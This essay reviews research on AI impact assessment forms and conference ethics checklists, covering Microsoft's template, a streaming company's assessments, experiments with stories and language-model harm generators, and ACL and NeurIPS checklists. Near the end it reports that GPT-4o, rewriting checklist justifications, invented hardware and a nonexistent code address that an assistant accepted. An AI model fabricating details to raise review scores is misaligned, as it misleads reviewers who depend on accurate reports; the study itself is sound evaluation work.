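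In another part of the form, the team describes the system's limitations, the uses it wasn't designed for, and how predictable failures and misuse would affect each stakeholder. The team then answers three yes-or-no questions to identify what Microsoft calls sensitive uses, which could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Finally, after setting out the system's data requirements, the team lists all the harms in one table, with initial ideas for mitigating each.

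Suppose the company that built the welfare office's fraud model used this template. The question about failures is the right one, but the company's data scientist could still answer "an unnecessary visit". The item on life opportunities would work better because it explicitly mentions social welfare benefits, so anyone who knows what the product is for would answer yes. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), such a case goes to a specialist programme run by the company's Office of Responsible AI. The form's simplest question would therefore bring in people who might think to ask whether payments stop during an inspection.

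The sign-off is weaker. At a minimum, the product manager verifies that the document is complete. Reviewers confirm that it benefited from different kinds of expertise "within the team", such as that of engineers, designers and data scientists. The template has no line for recording whether the team spoke to anyone listed in its stakeholder table. However, the team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

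The latest public version of the template appears to be from June 2022, but Microsoft rebuilt its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, over the year before the 2026 report. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for expert guidance, and Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses.

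Factual questions are appealing when a company has many assessments to process, because two employees are more likely to agree on whether a product affects access to healthcare than on how serious the effect would be. Whoever writes the rules that connect answers to requirements still has to make that judgement, and the process will miss any harm the rules don't anticipate, even if employees answer honestly.

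### 107 assessments at a streaming company

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on what employees write in these forms. It analyses 107 assessments of recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at a large audio-streaming company, and draws on interviews with eight employees. The company supported the research, and three of the five authors work or used to work at Spotify. Few outsiders could have read these assessments, but insiders may judge their own process more favourably.

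The form had more than two dozen questions. Teams described realistic worst-case scenarios, any tests for unequal outcomes, and what they would want from an outside auditor. The company meant the form to show where a deeper investigation was needed and did not treat the answers as a full audit.

Before starting the assessments, teams learned AI researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between harms of allocation, which are unfair distributions of opportunities or resources, and harms of representation, which are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group. The assessments also contained many examples of uneven quality of service.

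| Kind of harm | Examples that teams gave |
|---|---|
| Allocation | Artists with too few tracks get no automatic compilation of their work; popularity rankings hide new artists; an error ends someone's subscription |
| Representation | A podcast from one region reaches listeners elsewhere who find it inappropriate; listeners see nothing in their own language; the system groups artists with others they don't identify with |
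| Quality of service | Recommendations are less relevant in newly launched markets; search works less well for niche genres and non-English descriptions |

Some of these examples show how much a system's builders can contribute. The engineers who maintain a compilation feature know that it has a minimum number of tracks, which an outside expert on the music industry might never discover. Other examples depend on knowledge from outside the engineering team, such as what listeners in another country consider inappropriate.

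Ashar and colleagues found that no published classification of harms fitted the answers neatly. The closest were Crawford's and a longer one that adds quality of service, harm to personal relationships and harm to society. Fraud detection, for example, appears under all three headings in the table. A mistake can make a listener lose a subscription or mark members of a group as suspected cheats, and mistakes can happen more often to some accounts than others. The paper describes quality of service as a kind of allocation in one place and as a separate category in another.

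Even with training and examples, product teams often found the academic terms for harms too vague to act on. Ashar and colleagues recommend classifications for particular fields, and the company used the completed assessments to develop its own. Its later forms can therefore include harms that engineers mentioned in earlier ones. This improves the questionnaire, but only for harms that somebody in the company has already noticed.

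Teams also had trouble finding out whether a suspected harm was real. They didn't know how to measure fairness in a recommendation system, or whether poor results in one part of the world came from gaps in the data. Some had inherited old systems after a reorganisation and had no one who understood them well. Others depended on data from another team's system and couldn't get that team to prioritise a problem. Many said they lacked the time and engineers to run the tests the company's guidance called for.

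Teams at the streaming company wanted acceptable thresholds for fairness measures, with alerts when a system crossed them, whereas participants in the 2020 study's checklist workshops had worried that teams would game any fixed number. Both groups have a point. An instruction to "scrutinise" is too vague for an engineer to act on, but a threshold copied from another product may be unrelated to the harms this one causes, so someone who knows both the measurements and the listeners has to set it.

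At this company, trained representatives did much of that work. Each product team had one, who helped it complete the form, reviewed the answers, and turned them into a plan of work. Many teams relied on these representatives to make any progress on the problems they had found. Ashar and colleagues add that some of the fixes proposed on the form, such as changes by human editors, can't be understood without detailed knowledge of the product.

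The study therefore can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of the specialist representative who helped complete it. The company could find out by keeping each team's first draft and comparing it with the version the representative worked on. If most of the serious harms appeared only in the second version, the company would do better to add representatives than to add questions.

Ashar and colleagues credit the process with improvements to search and recommendations, less use of unnecessary data, and extra safety measures. They don't report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or compare these teams with others that had no form. The assessments record what employees thought might happen to artists and listeners, and the researchers acknowledge that involving people who have experienced specific harms is future work.

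### The company's discretion

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a 2021 paper by the legal scholar Selbst, considers what would happen if the law required companies to complete impact assessments. Only the company that builds a system has the information and expertise to assess it properly, so a regulator has to rely on the company's cooperation. The company also has a good deal of freedom to decide what to examine and how much to write down. Selbst expects the desire for profit and the fear of liability to shape how companies use that freedom.

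A team that writes "this model may wrongly cut off people's benefits" on an impact assessment form gives useful evidence to anyone who later sues the company, so a cautious lawyer may prefer "potential impact on users". Over time, the form can drift towards what scholars of organisations call symbolic compliance, where a company has the right procedures but they change very little about what it makes. Hiring outside assessors may not solve the problem. Selbst warns that they would depend on the industry for their income and would benefit from a reputation for being friendly to the companies they assess.

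Impact assessment forms can become a formality simply because employees are bored by them, even when nobody is acting in bad faith. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI (RAI) practices. A dedicated governance team had written templates and training materials and coached people through them, but data scientists mostly ignored the templates or did the minimum.

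One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none. The researchers suspect that people had learned from news coverage to think of AI harms as a matter of race and gender, and so felt excused from considering harms if their projects involved neither.

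This study covered one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they weren't allowed to record. It is still a useful check on the streaming study, because these data scientists also had specialists to help them. Coaching seems to achieve little when people see no reason to take part. Ashar and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Appeals to doing the right thing didn't always motivate employees who saw the assessment as overhead, and practical guidance and recognition from managers worked better. Nahar and colleagues went on to test whether vivid stories of harm would engage people more.

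Defenders of company assessments reply that the process can change what engineers notice, even if the documents are poor. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they had adapted the 2020 checklist to their own work, or how they would. Several thought the discussion was worth more than the finished list. One, who advised clients on AI projects, said that professionals gained a new awareness after working through such a template a few times. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews with volunteers who all had some experience of fairness work, and checklists probably work best on such people.

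In the same interviews, most participants expected product managers to adapt the checklist with help from data scientists. Few mentioned bringing in experts on the field where the system would operate, though one who worked in healthcare wanted to include clinicians, nurses and even "the person who has to do the billing in the end". Most participants didn't know who should decide whether an item was finished, and felt that nobody on their team had the expertise to approve it. One participant also saw a limit to the whole exercise, saying that the checklist is for people who engage in good faith.

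Selbst has a different reply to his own objection, one that depends less on companies' good faith. Impact assessments make companies consider harms early, but they also record what the companies decided and why, which lawmakers know very little about. These records can be useful even if companies don't comply fully. A regulator that received a few hundred honest but incomplete assessments could learn which problems recur and write better rules. Selbst also thinks that documenting decisions could gradually become part of the industry's culture, so regulators would have less need to enforce it.

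For that to work, companies have to share their records with outsiders. The streaming company used its 107 assessments to improve its own list of harms, but Ashar and colleagues say trade secrets and data privacy make it hard for outsiders to repeat the study. Canada's forms are public, though they may contain less technical detail. A law could require companies to give full assessments to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary. This would address most of the worry about trade secrets, but not the fear of lawsuits.

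Companies that buy AI from others can also struggle to get information about it from the developers. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes* summarises a report based on research with more than 60 companies, many of which had this problem, sometimes because the developer treated the information as proprietary. They also found it hard to tell whether their mitigations worked, partly because a system can behave differently in use than it did in testing. When risk managers recommended restrictions, business units sometimes resisted, and senior executives had to decide. The summary gives no figures for how common each problem was. The welfare office could easily have trouble getting information too. Its caseworkers know what a wrong flag does to a claimant, but they may depend on the provider to find out how often the model is likely to produce one.

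## Experiments on whether a form helps people foresee harms

The streaming company's 107 assessments record what its employees wrote, but not what they would have written without a form. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who use a form with similar people who don't, and see which group's list of harms is longer or better. Few studies do this; it is much easier to give everybody the form and ask what they thought of it.

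### Students with three official forms

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested three forms that organisations had already used: Canada's scored questionnaire, Microsoft's template, and a questionnaire from the US government's CIO Council. The participants were 38 university students who knew some machine learning and were taking an AI ethics course. In one 80-minute class in March 2023, they worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team filled in one form for an imaginary product, a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose chatbot, and the other half assessed one that interviewed job applicants.

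Each student answered the same questions before and after the exercise. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the average rating of how responsible machine-learning experts are for dealing with the problems rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Of the 19 students whose concern rating changed, 15 became more concerned.

The study had no comparison group without a form, and the researchers ran no significance tests. People who spend an hour discussing what could go wrong with a chatbot may well become more worried with or without a form, so these averages are weak evidence that the form had an effect.

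The students' lists of the most important issues are more informative. After the exercise, five students who had used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping, and no one who had used another form did. Several who had used the American form worried about children. Each form had a question about the subject its users raised. The researchers assigned students to teams at random, so for each form, the students who used the other two serve as a rough control group, and the questions probably led the students to think of these harms.

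This suggests that adding a question works, at least for a harm that the form's author already knows about. It is less clear whether the forms helped with anything else. Some students named effects that nobody had listed beforehand, such as lost jobs, and more of them suggested remedies, but they had also had an hour to talk.

The students found much the same faults in all three forms, which Johnson and Heidari group under four headings.

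- **Format:** The answers to open questions depended on the imagination of whoever was writing, while yes-or-no questions were too crude. Several students couldn't understand the Canadian score, and one wanted to see which other answers would have lowered it.
- **Content:** The forms left out some kinds of harm, yet also included questions that didn't apply to the product.
- **Feasibility:** Students didn't know the legal terms, had too little information about the product, and weren't sure how anyone would judge their answers.
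- **Effectiveness:** The wording about harms and remedies was often vague. One student noticed that the Canadian form asked whether a procedure existed without specifying what the procedure should involve.

Some of these complaints arose because the experiment gave the teams only a one-paragraph description of the product and no lawyer to consult. But a real team may know little more when a product is still an idea, which is when an assessment can change the most. Adding questions would fill some of the gaps in content, but it would also increase the number that don't apply, and it wouldn't help a team that can't answer the existing ones.

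All three forms worked worse for the chatbot without a fixed purpose. One student pointed out that its problems would depend on which industry used it, and the team could not know that.

### Interns with a week to think

People have little at stake in a class exercise, so it is useful to study them using a form on their own work. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) designed a "Societal Impact Assessment" template with 25 researchers at technology companies and 16 people with experience of impact assessments or responsible computing. The template's 16 questions cover who might be affected, what could go wrong and what to do about it. They include harms from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and using the research as intended.

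Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company then had a week to complete the template for their own projects. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 went back to it at least once. They rated it 4.07 out of 5 for helping them identify negative effects. One intern, who was developing technology for blind people, had assumed the technology could do no harm because its purpose was to help. While filling in the template, the intern thought of several unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

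That is what a form is supposed to achieve. But all 15 interns used the template, so there was no control group, and the results are the interns' own ratings and comments. The intern with the assistive technology might have thought of the same problems after an hour with a blank sheet of paper. A fair test would give half the interns a blank sheet instead of the template and have someone else judge both sets of answers.

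The template also suited some projects much better than others. An intern working on the theory of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results) spent 25 minutes and wrote 147 words, because most of the questions about impact didn't apply. Another spent two and a half hours and wrote more than 1,100 words. Eight of the 15 did not agree that they would use the template again, partly because of its length. One would use it again with the right incentive, such as a meeting where the team would discuss the answers.

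An expert who helped design the template had seen the same thing at their workplace, where the quality of assessments improved drastically once researchers learned that their manager and some senior executives would read them. This is only one person's recollection, but a company could easily test it by telling a random half of its teams that an executive will read their answers. If the expert is right, finding an executive to read the answers would help more than rewording the questions.

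### Making the finished assessment easier to use

Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs have tested two designs for the report an assessment produces. For the first, they worked with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts on a template based on the EU's AI Act and two sets of standards (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*). They filled it in for an app that helps people in meetings. Eight other practitioners and five compliance experts then read the completed report alongside a more conventional one and rated both on 12 statements.

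The readers thought the new report was more complete and covered a broader range of effects, and found both reports easy to follow. But the two had nearly the same content. The conventional one grouped the risks differently, described the app's use in full sentences and left out the list of benefits. So the ratings mostly reflect how the material was arranged. They can't show whether the template leads anyone to find more harms, because the readers were judging a report that other people had written.

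The second design is much shorter. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) put a system's benefits, risks, mitigations and data on a single card. They compared it with a full report in a much larger experiment, with 235 people in the United States. Each person used the card for one system and the report for another, in varying order. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and one that reads number plates in the car park. After reading, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

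| Group | People | Average score with the report | Average score with the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 65 | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 65 | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| General public | 105 | 1.91 | 2.92 |

All three groups also finished faster with the card. The compliance experts, for example, took about seven and a half minutes instead of ten. The comparison is sound, and the gain is large. The gain matters most when an assessment serves as a record for others to check, because people can't easily challenge a document they struggle to read.

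The experiment still doesn't measure foresight, because the card and the report both gave people a list of risks to write about. If the assessor had missed a serious harm, it would have been missing from both, and an email could have scored 5 without mentioning it. A few participants worried that the card was too simple and might be missing something.

### Stories as a prompt

Two studies come closest to testing whether a form helps people foresee harms. In both, people read stories of harm before they filled in a form. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, described the possible benefits and harms of a consumer health product. All of them filled in a model card, a standard document about an AI model's purpose and limits. One group started with the card. A second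 group first read stories, written by a language model, about people such a product had helped or harmed. A third group also discussed the stories with simulated experts.

The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, 79.1% of the harms fell into three types: damage to health or wellbeing, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. The other groups spread their answers more widely, as measured by Shannon entropy, which here is zero if every answer falls into one type and about 4.1 if the answers divide equally among all 17. The entropy was 2.3 without stories, 2.9 with stories, and 3.7 with stories and discussion. Only the last group mentioned cultural harms or harms to political and civic life.

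Unlike most of the others, this study has a control group, but all the participants filled in the same form, so it shows only the effect of adding stories to the form. A wider spread of answers isn't necessarily better. If the main danger of a stress monitor is that it leaks people's medical data, the group that kept writing about privacy was right. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

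Nahar and colleagues had watched data scientists ignore templates, so they wanted to test stories on people who didn't already care about responsible AI. To recruit them, they advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning models in general. The 29 practitioners they recruited each filled in two parts of Microsoft's template about a project of their own. They did the first part without stories and the second with stories about their project generated by the language model GPT-4o.

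Some participants got plain stories, which the model wrote from a simple instruction. Others got vivid ones, from a longer process that repeatedly revised the stories to make them concrete, surprising and severe. In one vivid story, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. Because hardly anyone uses the accessible lift, the system keeps postponing its maintenance until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

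| Average per person | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named in the first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms named in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Because the part without stories always came first, practice could partly explain the change from one part to the next. Comparing the two groups on the second part avoids this problem, and the group given the vivid stories clearly did better. One participant, who worked on software that writes code, first said that the risk of harm to society in his field was very low, and he listed nothing in the first part. After reading the stories, he acknowledged that such software could work less well for programmers who don't write in English.

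The plain stories were a weak comparison, though. In a separate check of 240 stories, only 1.7% of the plain ones counted as concrete, compared with all of the vivid ones. A good example from a colleague might have worked as well as a vivid story. The five participants who already promoted responsible AI named about as many harms with either kind of story, which fits the idea that stories mainly help by getting people to take the form seriously.

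Nobody measured whether the extra harms were likely to happen. The process was designed to pick the most severe stories, and the researchers found some of them overly dramatic. This is a minor problem when the aim is to make people think. It could be a bigger one on a form where people also estimate how probable each harm is, because a memorable story can make a rare event seem common.

### Language models that propose harms

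In both studies, people still had to name the harms themselves. Other tools have a language model do it. The best known is AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), from researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) describes how AHA! works, then presents its own version.

The user describes a system, such as software that screens job applications, and lists some people it could affect and some ways it could go wrong. A language model, originally GPT-3, adds to the list of people. The tool then makes a table with a row for each kind of person and a column for each kind of failure, such as wrongly rejecting someone or making the same mistake repeatedly. For every cell, the model writes a short story about that failure happening to that person. Finally, both the model and paid online workers describe the harm the person in the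 story would suffer.

The table is a good idea, with or without a language model, because it makes people consider combinations they tend to skip when filling in a blank form. For instance, they have to consider what a wrong rejection means for the hiring manager as well as for the applicant.

Farsight, another tool, prompts developers about risks while they are still building a prototype. According to Nahar and colleagues, it shows them news reports about related systems. These reports describe harms that actually happened, but they can cover only harms that journalists noticed, and data scientists may dismiss a familiar headline as irrelevant to their own work.

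In the evaluation of AHA!, 93% of the harms were "meaningful". The researchers also interviewed nine practitioners and academics about it. Some liked its coverage and thought a long list of harms could persuade managers to take the risks seriously, while others feared that people would rely on AHA! too much.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the tool with GPT-3.5, without the online workers, and ran it on the same five uses of AI: hiring, loans, diagnosing disease, moderating social media, and checking employees' messages. They counted a harm as meaningful if it followed plausibly from the failure, was really harmful, and affected the person in question. They found a meaningful harm in 93.7% of the cells where the story made sense, or about 85% of all cells.

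The model did much worse at naming the fundamental rights at stake. Only 58.2% of its answers were meaningful, again excluding the nonsensical stories. It sometimes misnamed a right, for example by describing the right to health and calling it the right to life. It also rated nearly every harm as severe and likely, which makes the ratings useless for deciding which harms to deal with first.

The bad likelihood ratings may be partly due to the instructions. The tool had the model rate how likely a harm was from a description of it, without any information about how often the system made mistakes, so a human expert would have had to guess too.

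GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the 58.2% figure is a poor guide to how well a current model would identify rights. A more lasting problem is that the test accepts generic statements as meaningful harms. For example, "the applicant experiences distress and missed opportunities" meets all three conditions, but it is true of almost any hiring system. The model's answers did vary by field, with more lost opportunities in hiring and more damage to wellbeing in medicine. But none of the five descriptions involved a particular employer or hospital, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would identify what was unusual about one.

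Even a general suggestion can be useful. For the welfare office's fraud model, a language model would probably have listed the risk that a claimant could lose income and fall behind on the rent. That would have given the data scientist a reason to call a caseworker, who knows that payments stop during an inspection.

A current model with access to the office's written rules might find that out without the caseworker. It would have much more trouble with anything nobody has written down, such as inspectors who find nothing wrong but are too busy to close the case. The model would also suggest dozens of other harms, and somebody would have to work out which apply to this office.

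### Time saved and human command

Zhang and colleagues argue on practical grounds for letting a machine write the first draft. A proper rights assessment needs research, outside experts and the people affected, which small organisations may be unable to afford. At an early stage, when only developers and product owners are involved, a tool could bring up harms that they have little incentive to look for. Zhang and colleagues didn't time anyone, however, so it's still unclear how much work a draft saves. A reviewer who has to find the two in five rights that the draft gets wrong may save very little.

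*No Walkovers*, an article from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), argues for keeping people in charge of human rights assessments. Rowena Rodrigues of the firm Trilateral Research wrote it after a discussion among human rights practitioners in June 2026. She accepts that AI tools save time and money, fill gaps in an assessor's knowledge and widen the range of effects considered, and she expects their use in these assessments to become standard.

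She objects to assessments where a person only signs off on a model's output. In what she calls a "human-in-command" approach, someone with expertise in human rights sets the scope, takes part at every stage, and can reject the output. She argues that a model may miss effects nobody has documented, and that it can't properly check what is happening to people with little presence online. When it summarizes a consultation, it may drop a small group's views because they look statistically insignificant. She also argues that whoever decides whose concerns come first should be someone who can be held accountable for the decision.

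These are arguments rather than experimental findings, and better models may weaken some of them. The stories study does give some support to her warning that reviewers accept plausible text too readily. One participant with plain stories asked whether he could just copy one into the form. Another wrote only that the harm was as described in the generated scenarios.

Human command requires experts, whom small organisations struggle to afford. It could still cost less than an assessment without AI if the expert spends time on interviews instead of drafting. As a low-cost safeguard, the team could write its own list of harms before looking at the model's, so that the model can only add to what people already know.

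Rodrigues also recommends keeping a record of which effects the AI tool identified, who reviewed them, and whether the reviewer agreed. If reviewers almost never disagree with the tool, either the tool is very good or the reviewers have stopped checking its output. An organisation could find out which by adding a few false harms to the drafts.

### Checking predictions against what happened

None of these experiments followed a system into use to see which predicted harms occurred. The students' chatbot was imaginary, and the interns had only a week. Nahar and colleagues contacted participants two months later and asked what they had done since, but not whether anyone had been harmed. So a group that names more harms may have better foresight, or may just produce a longer list.

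*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) instead collects the harms that people describe on Reddit. It leaves open whether users' anxieties reliably predict later harms. Its sources are also skewed, since Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

Predictions of harm are hard to check. If a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Many harms also go unrecorded; for example, a claimant who loses her flat may never learn that software had flagged her.

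One solution is to use systems whose harms are now well known. Researchers could give people only the description available before launch and see whether those with a form name the harms that followed. This would be quick, and nobody could act on the answers to prevent the harms, which have already happened. It would be a poor test of a language model, though, because its training data may include reports of the harms. Researchers would need cases that became public after the model's training ended.

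Canada already has some of what a study of new systems would need. Departments publish their assessments before launch, which fixes their predictions, and under the draft of the 2025 amendments they would record complaints and unexpected effects afterwards. Das and colleagues compared one of these assessments, for visas, with applicants' posts. With the departments' own records, researchers could make the same comparison for dozens of systems and count how many of the recorded harms appear anywhere in the original answers.

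## The checklists that AI researchers fill in with their papers

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the largest conferences require a checklist with every paper. A single conference can produce several thousand completed checklists, all with the same questions.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a society for research on natural language processing (NLP), meaning software that handles human language. Its checklist includes a question about the risks of the work. Organisers now publish the checklists of accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025, one of the field's main conferences, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Anyone can therefore compare the answers with the paper, which outsiders couldn't do with the streaming company's assessments.

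### The 23 questions

The Responsible NLP Checklist dates from December 2021, when ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) described it as "intended to inform and educate". It combines earlier checklists on reproducing experiments and on research ethics with the data questions that Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) proposed. It has five lead questions, which introduce 18 detailed ones.

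| Part | Papers it applies to | What the authors confirm they reported |
|---|---|---|
| A | All | Limitations, potential risks |
| B | Those that use or create data, code or models | Credit to creators, licences, intended use, privacy and offensive content, documentation, statistics |
| C | Those with computational experiments | Model size and computing used, settings, statistics, software |
| D | Those with annotators or human participants | Instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval, demographics |
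| E | Those whose authors used AI assistants | How they used them |

Question A2 is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for ACL conferences, suggests risks such as disinformation, surveillance and unfairness to disadvantaged groups. It advises authors to consider what happens when the technology works, when it gives wrong results and when somebody misuses it. It also acknowledges that many papers will be foundational research with no particular application.

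In question B4, authors confirm that they discussed how they checked their data for offensive content and information that identifies people, and how they protected or anonymised the data.

Authors who answer yes must cite the section of the paper that contains the information, and those who answer no must give a reason or supply what is missing. An answer of "not applicable" (N/A) doesn't need an explanation. Reviewers use the checklist as one factor in judging the paper. Answering no is not grounds for rejection, but ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically leave out the section references and reasons, or fill in the checklist misleadingly.

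Reviewers can also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which starts from the checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* remind ethics reviewers that their job is "not just about ticking boxes". ACL admits that it doesn't have enough people to do all the ethics reviewing it would like.

### What authors wrote at EMNLP 2025

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, August 2026) analyzes all 3,214 checklists from the conference's main track and from Findings, a second track for papers with narrower contributions or less exhaustive evaluations. Jinnath and Zhao used software, including a language model, to extract 73,922 answers and the explanations beside them. They compared 2,911 items with the original documents and found three errors.

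| | Main track | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,809 | 1,405 |
| Yes | 57.8% | 55.5% |
| No | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| N/A | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| Explanations for "no" that were empty or had ten words or fewer | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Papers with a contradiction between a lead question and a detailed one | 15.5% | 18.1% |

The contradictions come from authors who answered no to a lead question and yes to one that depended on it. Some denied using or creating any data, code or models, for example, and then confirmed that they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure for contradictions, 6%, and doesn't explain the difference.)

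Of the 2,074 explanations for "no" answers in the main track, 721 were brief and 213 were empty. Typical weak explanations were "Not applicable to our work" and "Our work contains no risks", which add no information to the "no".

Word count is a crude measure of quality, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. One author explained answering "no" to the question about licences with "The artifacts are used with their original license." That is a reasonable explanation, but at eight words it is too short to pass. Another wrote, "We only used AI tools (e.g. Grammarly) for small grammatical corrections." This passes with 11 words, but would fail without "small". The 213 empty explanations are much stronger evidence of carelessness than the 721 brief ones.

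"Yes" answers have problems too. Authors often cited the same few sections for many questions, and the worst checklist had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. ACL's guidance allows this, since one section can cover several topics, but it makes the answers slow to check. Some authors cited their limitations section as evidence that they had discussed risks, although that section covered only technical weaknesses. Jinnath and Zhao didn't measure how often this happened, so far fewer papers could discuss risks than the checklist answers suggest.

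### Why the questions on risks and data did badly

On A2, 53% of main-track authors did not answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao describe them as dismissing the risks of their work, which is too strong. The answer was no for only 223 papers, about 12%, so most of the rest of the 53% seem to have chosen N/A. Authors who answered no also said only that they hadn't discussed risks, not that they believed there were none.

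Still, 17.1% of those who answered no (about 38 papers) gave no explanation, the highest share for any question. By contrast, only 3.1% of the 324 who answered no to the question about reporting their use of AI assistants gave no explanation.

The rules make it easy to avoid A2. Every paper must answer it, but an author can choose N/A without giving a reason. The checklist published with a paper by Jin, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) at a later conference has no answer to A2, so leaving it blank doesn't necessarily prevent publication.

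Authors may also not know the answer. Suppose a team develops a better method for detecting contradictions between two documents. The team knows how many hours of computing it used, but not that a welfare office will one day use the method to compare claimants' letters, or that it will more often flag people writing in their second language. No caseworker could warn the team, because no office uses the method yet. N/A may be an honest answer for such a paper, though a sentence about who might use the method would help whoever assesses the finished product.

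B4 had the fewest yes answers in its part of the checklist and the highest share of N/A answers of any question on the checklist. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that many researchers use public datasets and assume that privacy isn't their concern, or don't check. Readers can't tell these researchers from those whose data contains nothing about people, so a short reason for each N/A would help.

The study's broader finding, that authors comply less with questions on ethics than with those on reproducibility, is weaker than it looks. Part D, on annotators and participants, received less than a third as many yes answers as the other parts, but many NLP papers involve no annotators, so their authors are right not to answer yes.

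Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the detailed questions when an author answers no to the lead question. This would remove the contradictions but might also hide useful answers, since an author who denies using any data and then describes a dataset has probably misread the lead question. Jinnath and Zhao also recommend a minimum word count and closer scrutiny of papers that don't discuss risks. Closer scrutiny is the better idea, because authors can easily meet a word count without thinking, as an experiment at another conference had already shown.

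### NeurIPS and its checklist assistant

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tried several formats. In 2020 it required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) examined these statements and found that authors tended to discuss positive effects more than negative ones. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports a survey of 50 researchers, who saw the statement as a burden, although most spent less than two hours on it.

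The following year, NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist developed with dozens of researchers and experts in AI ethics. By 2024 it had 15 questions, including one on positive and negative effects on society. The template, reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), requires a sentence or two of justification for every answer, even N/A. Organisers reject papers without a checklist and publish the final checklist with each accepted paper.

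In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant based on the language model GPT-4 at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. Authors could submit a draft before the deadline. For each checklist question, the model compared the authors' answer and justification with the paper and the conference's guidelines, then suggested improvements. Only the authors saw the results.

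The assistant received 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. It gave every submission "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half of them on 12 or more. About 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it found it useful, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than had expected to. Among 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. In one case, the model treated a thought experiment as a real experiment, and its feedback requested more details of how it was run.

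Thirty-five survey responses described specific changes. In 14, authors planned to improve their justifications, and in six they planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. Authors resubmitted 40 papers, and 39 of them had at least one rewritten justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on social impact from N/A to yes.

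These authors were volunteers, and there was no control group, so some might have made the same changes anyway. Longer justifications also don't necessarily mean better papers. To test this, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions without changing the papers. It had three attempts, the same limit as real authors, and could use the assistant's feedback each time. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The model sometimes made up computer hardware that the paper never mentioned, or a web address for code that didn't exist, and the assistant accepted both.

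A reviewer could catch the fake address by clicking on it. A smooth, model-written paragraph about social impact would be harder to catch, because it might contain nothing false. If ACL adopted a minimum word count, authors could use a model to meet it.

The assistant also scored the question on NeurIPS's code of ethics inconsistently. When the researchers ran the assistant repeatedly on the same papers, this was the only question where scores varied about as much between runs as between papers.

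NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such an assistant could help authors but might be "a poor substitute for human review". The checklist is still mandatory, according to the conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), but the instructions for authors don't mention an assistant. When reviewers flag a paper, an ethics committee can comment on it, but only the conference's program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, in extreme cases.

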